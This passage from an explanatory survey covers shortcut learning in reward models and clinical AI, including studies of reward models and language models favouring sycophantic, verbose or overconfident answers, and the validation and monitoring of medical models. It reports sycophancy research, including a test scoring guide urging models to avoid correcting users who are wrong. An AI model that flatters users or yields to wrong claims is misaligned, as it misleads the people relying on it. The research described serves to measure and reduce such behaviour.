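Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, was another problem. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With this suggestion, reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

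Raters may be only partly responsible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to measure how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
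| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims shows that a small average can hide a strong preference in one part of the data. A weak tendency to agree can also grow during training. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), agreement increases if agreeable answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers.

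### Balancing lengths and separating style from quality

The most direct defence is to match preference pairs on length, much as subsampling balances groups. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the pairs into those where the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one and those where it is shorter, then draws a balanced sample from both. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a similar split to diagnose length bias, since a reward model that relies on length does well when the chosen answer is longer and badly when it is shorter.

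Another option is to give the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training then rewards correlation between the length output and the number of words, and penalises any correlation between the quality output and length. An earlier method of this kind, ODIN, suppresses the influence of length for every request. Bu and colleagues argue that this goes too far, because people want a long answer to some questions and a short one to others. Their method, ALBM, has a third output that reads the request and decides how much length should count:

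score = quality + (weight for this request) × length score.

They compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the last column, GPT-4o judges the resulting language models against one trained on the standard reward model. Before reinforcement learning, the average answer length was 198.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Average answer length after training | Wins and losses |
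| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% and 28% |

Balancing removed the length bias but lowered accuracy by three points, and the resulting language model lost far more comparisons than it won. Some of that apparent loss in quality may come from the judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested several chatbots as judges, including GPT-4o, and length was one of the features on which those chatbots differed most from people.

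Developers can also subtract a length penalty from a reward model's score without changing the model itself. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using RM-Bench. Each comparison in RM-Bench pairs a better answer with a worse one. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, and the worse answer does in the Hard part. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a simple penalty raised accuracy on Hard from 49.8% to 59.6% and lowered it on Easy from 88.4% to 82.4%. A more flexible correction raised Hard to 80.1% but lowered Easy to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the second correction mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

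### Counterfactual answers

Counterfactual pairs train a reward model not to favour a particular feature, such as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature. A language model added it to the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer remained the winner. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

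The training increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often than people did, so further training against these features overcorrected. In every new pair, the answer with the added feature is the rejected one, which teaches the model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it.

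Training on pairs labelled as ties can discourage a reward model from favouring superficial features such as formatting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them equally good. If only one answer has bullet points, the model learns not to reward bullet points alone, because both answers are now irrelevant. The method also uses pairs that differ in a real aspect of quality, so the model still learns to prefer better answers. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, similarly constructs pairs that separate content quality from wordiness.

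### Changing the instructions or the labels

Better instructions for raters might prevent some of these habits, but the evidence is indirect. The three datasets in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study differ in how people gave their ratings. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of an open website, HH-RLHF's ratings come from paid crowd workers told to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's come from annotators recruited in five countries to study differences in values. The Community Alignment ratings showed almost no overall preference for agreement. But the requests and answers also differed between datasets, so the instructions may not explain the result.

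The same researchers ran an experiment on instructions for automated judges. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small language model, using guides that emphasised either the value or its opposite.

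Inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the user needed correcting, averaged 39.9% with the first kind of guide, 36.9% with the second and 37.9% with a neutral guide. The largest difference was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The wording of the guide therefore affects inappropriate agreement, but most of it remained even with guides that opposed these values.

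Correcting the labels can have a larger effect when the problem is the raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to describe what people prefer in a dataset without naming the features in advance. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Movva and colleagues report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. They also found that Reddit users like jokes and informality while HH-RLHF annotators dislike them, so whether a preference is a defect in the labels depends partly on who will use the model. Ravuru and Srivastava's search for spurious patterns in RewardBench2 could also suggest which labels to check.

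### Removing a feature inside the model

A team can also edit a trained reward model without collecting new preferences. Fein and colleagues find a direction by subtracting the model's average activations for one kind of answer, such as concise answers, from its average activations for another, such as wordy answers. They remove that direction from every answer's activations before the model computes the score, much as P-ClArC does for images.

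Removing the length direction cut the correlation between score and length in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the hedging direction left that average at 70.1%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

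The edit can also remove useful information. In one model, the full edit lowered the correlation between the model's preference for stated confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, while an edit of half the strength left it at 0.35. In another model, the full edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

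Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last layer, which computes the score as w · h, where h is the list of activations. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimate the direction C in which the activations vary with it, and change the weights to

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C.

The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much the edit may reduce accuracy on validation data. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how much they affect the scores, without needing data on which answers people preferred.

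Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench. On a set of real votes where style and preference conflict, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than guessing. The researchers then used one of the reward models to train two small language models, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

| Language model | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
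| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Verbosity and sycophancy both fell, while judged quality rose in one case and stayed level in the other. The sycophancy result is more encouraging than what Fein and colleagues found, though it comes from different models and a different measure.

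Shinoda and colleagues make a smaller change. They identify the neurons most strongly correlated with five style features, less than 2% of the total, and fix each at its median value. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this avoided the losses that length penalties caused on the Easy part of RM-Bench, but accuracy on the Hard part stayed at about 49%. The benefit was clearer when they used an edited 2-billion-parameter reward model to provide preferences for training a language model. The trained model won 50.1% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 47.5% without the edit and 40.2% with a length penalty. When the comparison controlled for length, the length penalty did better, with 44.5% against 41.9% for the neuron edit.

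Researchers can also remove a feature while fine-tuning the language model itself. Fein and colleagues cite work by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who removed directions found with sparse autoencoders to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that editing activations has changed sycophantic behaviour in selected language models, but that researchers still need to repeat this on other types.

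### When shorter answers become overconfident

Fixing one bias can strengthen another, as in the Whac-a-Mole dilemma with image shortcuts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a good reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in the answer. With the strongest penalty the following changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
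| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A plausible reason is that hedging takes words, so a language model trained to be brief drops the hedges. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher.

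Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. A corrected reward model with the same scores on the fixed set can lead to success, substitution of another bias or overcorrection, depending on which language model developers train with it. The fixed set doesn't contain the answers that the language model will write after training. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved it, but the papers did not report what happened to all the relevant biases. Liu and colleagues partly meet this standard in their main results for *BiasReducer*, which cover length and sycophancy after training but not confidence.

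### Filtering the pretraining text

A language model first learns from pretraining text, and the choice of that text could affect which shortcuts appear later. Three of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study shared a training procedure but started from different language models. Of the two with 8 billion parameters, the one built on Qwen favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases and the one built on Llama in 31%. The starting model therefore seems to matter, although Qwen and Llama differ in much more than their pretraining text.

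*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests how filtering the pretraining text might help. If amplification depends on the answers the starting model already tends to produce, removing flattering or evasive dialogue could leave fewer such answers to reward. But these preference studies did not vary the pretraining text, so they don't show that filtering works.

Removing spam and duplicates may make a language model more accurate on everything, so better benchmark scores after filtering wouldn't show that the model relies less on shortcuts. To measure an effect on shortcuts, developers could train two models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text, then compare how much each one's answers change when the user states a wrong opinion. If the filter is useful, the model trained on filtered text would change its answers less, even if both models are equally accurate when the user states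 no opinion.

### Larger models and broader data

Some evidence suggests that these problems shrink as models improve. Fein and colleagues compared two reward models from the same family. The model with 0.6 billion parameters favoured the user's wrong answer 43% of the time, while the model with 8 billion did so 24% of the time. The larger model also agreed more often when the user was right (96% compared with 84%). Inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% among the 14 language models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, and some Claude models were close to zero.

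Size alone doesn't explain such differences, however. A third reward model, which also has 8 billion parameters but was trained differently, favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of five reward models, the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench before any correction.

Shinoda and colleagues' results separate general ability from reliance on style most clearly.

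| Reward model | Easy (better answer has more style) | Hard (worse answer has more style) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion parameters | 86.7% | 45.7% | 41.0 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 88.4% | 49.8% | 38.6 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 92.8% | 52.4% | 40.4 points |

The largest model is better on both parts, but the gap between them is almost the same as for a model one thirty-fifth its size. On RewardBench, however, the largest model's accuracy was nearly equal whether the preferred answer was longer (96.7%) or shorter (95.7%). A team that tested only for length bias on RewardBench would have concluded that the model had no problem with style.

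More data doesn't necessarily help if it comes from the same process. Ravuru and Srivastava cite 2021 research that found systematic annotation biases make spurious correlations more pronounced as datasets grow. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the effect of scale on sycophancy depends on the setting, and some studies find that larger models are more sycophantic.

Even a low rate can depend on what the model has been told about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures don't estimate how often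 inappropriate agreement occurs in ordinary use. The strongest models now available are newer than these 14 and may do better.

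## Testing the result before release and in use

After correcting the data or the model, a team still has to find out how the model behaves on the cases it will meet in use. A random test split can't show this because it contains the same shortcuts as the training data. A fuller test plan has five steps:

1. Report accuracy for every group, with the number of cases behind each figure.
2. Test the model on data from another site or a later period.
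3. Change the suspected shortcuts on purpose and measure how the outputs change.
4. Run the model silently beside current practice, so that nobody sees or acts on its outputs.
5. Release the model and monitor it.

A 2026 review of heart-rhythm treatment, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, proposes a similar order. After the silent run, it adds early studies with clinicians and a randomised trial comparing treatment with and without the model.

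### How many cases each group needs

If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table applies this to a group in which the model is 80% accurate. The last column shows how often this model would score higher than one with a true accuracy of 70%, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated.

| Cases in the group | Margin of error | Better model scores higher |
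| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Too few to calculate | 36% |
| 25 | ±16 points | about 75% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 94% |
| 400 | ±4 points | over 99% |

Delzer and Bender had to choose between models using two validation images from each small group. With two images, a model that guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent, they tie in 45% of such comparisons and the worse one wins in 19%.

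Picking the highest-scoring of many models also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a team tests 20 models on 25 cases each from the same kind of group, and all are truly 80% accurate on that group. The highest score will average about 93% by luck, so the team needs to retest the chosen model on a test set that played no part in the choice. Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model is 80% accurate in each of four groups and is tested on 25 cases from each, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 72%.

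More cases reduce both errors. As with training data, searching specifically for a rare group usually takes less effort than collecting cases at random.

### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks that read chest X-rays work at other hospitals. The researchers used 158,323 images from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows AUC on new patients.

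| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test, so a model can raise its score by recognising the hospital. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Reporting each hospital separately would have shown that the pooled score was inflated, even without the Indiana data.

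The same network also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling may have helped it there. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The precision of an AUC estimate depends more on the size of the rarer class than on the total number of images.

To isolate the effect of the hospital shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

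A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether each test image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

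Large drops in performance on outside data remain common. In *NeuroPlast* (2026), a network trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate on similar images and 79.5% accurate on a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh. A skin-lesion network trained on images from Vienna detected 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in Barcelona. Such a drop is a reason to look for shortcuts, but differences in patients or labels can also cause it.

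Internal scores may not show which model to choose for a new site. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) compared nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs. Their internal AUCs were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their results on two outside datasets differed sharply.

### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly.

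In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second, meant as a fairer test, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of about 0.99 when they tested the networks on new images from their own dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The networks therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The AUC fell whichever dataset the networks were trained on, even though the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also appeared when Spanish images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes a difference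 in labelling a less likely explanation.

The researchers then edited the images to test suspected shortcuts. X-rays usually carry a marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. In one pair of images, they moved the marker from the positive image onto the negative one. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the estimated probability from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the marker had a significantly larger effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score.

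An outside test alone would have missed some of the shortcuts. At both sites, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both sites, a model can use it and still do well on the outside data. Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube, do well at many hospitals and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

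The COVID-19 study appeared in a journal in 2021. That year, DeGrave said in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later tested ten models, including COVID-Net, on a British national collection. Their AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, far below those in the early reports. The models did only slightly worse at a British hospital trust that had not supplied training data, but they did poorly on international data.

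### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

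Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%), of which about one in eight involved sepsis. It detected 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model added little to what doctors already knew.

Part of the disagreement with Epic came from how sepsis cases were labelled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could have been relying on doctors' existing suspicions of infection. The 2021 study did not test this possibility or establish why the model performed poorly.

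Results at other hospitals were mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the Epic model also did poorly in two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several such studies.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. This version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

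| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC for sepsis within four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

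The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, where the old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied so much between sites that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

The first row also makes the model look more useful than the second row does. Scoring by visit treats a case as caught if any earlier score crossed the threshold, even days before. To find one case of sepsis within the next four hours, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores.

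The last row shows another limitation. The model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a count was available. At Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Any test report should state how many cases the test excluded and why.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

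### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model receives live data but staff don't see its outputs. Its predictions therefore can't affect patients' treatment or outcomes. The trial also reveals inputs that arrive too late to use, because the model has only what is in the record when it makes each prediction.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital of a model that predicted, at admission, how long each child would stay. The trial ran for six months in 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them with the actual lengths of stay month by month.

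A silent trial should measure more than accuracy. The antiarrhythmic review recommends checking missing inputs, delays, results by subgroup, and how often the model is run on patients it was not designed for. Group size matters when checking subgroup results, because a group that made up 2% of those 1,052 admissions would contain only about 21 children.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. The studies' methods varied widely, and the reviewers found no formal guidelines. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, one of the researchers says the team would like silent trials to become mandatory.

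Silent testing is harder once a hospital depends on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues could run only the old version of the sepsis model silently, while the new one was live, because the hospitals were using its alerts in patient care.

### Monitoring after release

The most direct check is to keep measuring outcomes by group. Hospitals can use control charts, which plot a measure over time and mark the range expected from chance. Suppose a model normally makes errors in 20% of a group's cases, and the team investigates when the rate is more than three standard errors above that. With 100 cases a month, the threshold for investigating is 32%. With 25 cases a month it is 44%, so the error rate could double without prompting an investigation. Combining four months of data brings the threshold back to 32% but delays the warning.

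Outcomes can also arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Other outcomes are never observed. If doctors take biopsies only from skin lesions that a model flags, the hospital may not learn about the cancers the model misses. Experts then need to check a random sample of the cases the model did not flag.

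A team can detect changes in the inputs, called input drift, before outcomes are known by tracking the mix of scanners, the share of missing values and the ages of patients. But a shortcut can fail without input drift. If the two skin clinics in the earlier example began to see equal shares of malignant lesions, the photographs could look much the same overall, but the clinic a photograph came from would no longer predict the diagnosis. Auditors can detect this by recomputing the attribute's utility on recent labelled cases.

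Override rates show how often people reject the model's output. A sudden rise in one department may be an early sign that the model is failing there. A low rate is harder to interpret, because people may accept wrong outputs as well as right ones. For AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends tracking human approval rates along with errors and the tools the agent uses.

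### When the model changes its own labels

A useful model can appear to get worse because people act on its warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. After release, doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of those 80 deteriorations.

| Measure | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 150 (27%) |
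| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 850 (2.4%) | 20 of 850 (2.4%) |

The model is exactly as good as before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, offer a correction. They estimate the model's effect on the overall outcome rate from how many more patients receive treatment and how well the treatment works. In this example the effect is 60/1,000 − 100/1,000, or −0.04. The corrected share of flagged patients who would deteriorate is

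observed share − effect / share flagged = 0.267 + 0.04/0.15 = 0.53,

which is the figure from before release.

In simulations, this method recovered the true performance. But it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get if doctors choose treatment for reasons missing from the records. It also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts, so it would not directly apply to Epic's model, which scores patients repeatedly. A simpler check is the last row of the table, which doesn't change as long as the model affects only the patients it flags. Ansari and colleagues also discuss withholding the model's outputs for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care.

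Alerts can also make a model look better. The 2026 study counts a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders could turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version's release, which is some evidence against a large effect. The radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues is more worrying because the AUC rose as more patients died. Teams therefore need to monitor patient outcomes as well as how well the model predicts.

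### When to withdraw or retrain

A team can act on a bad result more easily if it has agreed on the response before release. The following triggers are a reasonable starting point, but the exact limits depend on the harm an error can cause.

| What the team finds | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A serious injury that the model may have contributed to | Suspend use and investigate |
| Accuracy in a group clearly below the agreed minimum | Stop using the model for that group, or altogether if staff can't identify the group reliably |
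| Changing an irrelevant feature often changes the answer | Withdraw the model, correct the data or the model, and repeat all the tests |
| A new scanner, record system, model version or prompt | Repeat the relevant tests before continuing |
| Input drift with no known change in accuracy | Label a recent sample from each group before deciding |
| Too few outcomes to judge a group | Collect more, and don't report the group as safe |

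Retraining on recent data can fail if doctors have been treating the patients a model flags, because the new model may learn to rate those patients as low risk, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate the outcome under a stated treatment. These avoid the problem if the team can account for why doctors chose each treatment.

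There is little evidence on how well organisations carry out such plans. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI in clinical use, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but few studies of how organisations monitor, change or retire them.

### Why unknown shortcuts can remain

An edit test covers only the features that someone thought to edit. A COVID-19 model that passed a test with swapped markers could still rely on the position of the shoulders. Measuring accuracy by group has the same limitation, because someone has to define the groups. At Mount Sinai, nobody would have grouped the images by colour scheme before noticing that some were inverted.

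Outside data and silent trials can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if its link with the label changes at the new site or during the trial. These tests can also miss rare shortcuts. If a misleading feature appears in one case in 1,000, a test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. About 3,000 cases are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single error would barely affect the score.

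Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers on the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that problems "only become clear once you look at many images". Teams should therefore keep examining errors after a model has passed its tests and add each new shortcut they find to the next round of edits. The test report should list the groups, sites, dates and edits it covers, so that a hospital with a different scanner or patient population knows what it still needs to check.

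## How well human reviewers catch model errors

When tests may have missed a shortcut, the remaining safeguard is often a person who checks each output before it takes effect. For example, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they overturn correct ones.

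### When review adds errors

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors, which leaves 60. They also overturn 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45. After review there are 105 errors, five more than before.

Review reduces errors only if corrections outnumber wrong overrides:

e × c > (1 − e) × w,

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. With c at 40% and w at 5%, review helps only if the model is wrong in more than 11% of cases. The table applies the same rates to three models, each with 1,000 cases.

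| Model errors | Errors that reviewers correct | Correct outputs that they overturn | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The more accurate a model is, the more careful its reviewers must be not to overturn correct outputs. If a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, reviewers who correct 40% of the errors fix 8. They reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 8 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 0.8%.

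The last row has the same error rate as the bird classifier that used only the background. Review would triple the classifier's total errors, but if reviewers corrected four of the ten errors in each small group, accuracy in those groups would rise from 0% to 40%. Review could therefore be worthwhile if errors in the small groups do much more harm than errors elsewhere.

### Checking figures from company reports

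Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both undercorrection, their term for accepting a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection, their term for rejecting a correct one. Each of 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models make on this task.

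Scoring covered the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting every suggestion 57%. The workers averaged about 67%.

The workers' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One suggestion was correct, but seeing this took specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Errors due to shortcuts may often be among the harder ones to catch, because a reviewer has to know the subject well enough to reach the right answer independently.

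Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for workers' characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did seeing three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start.

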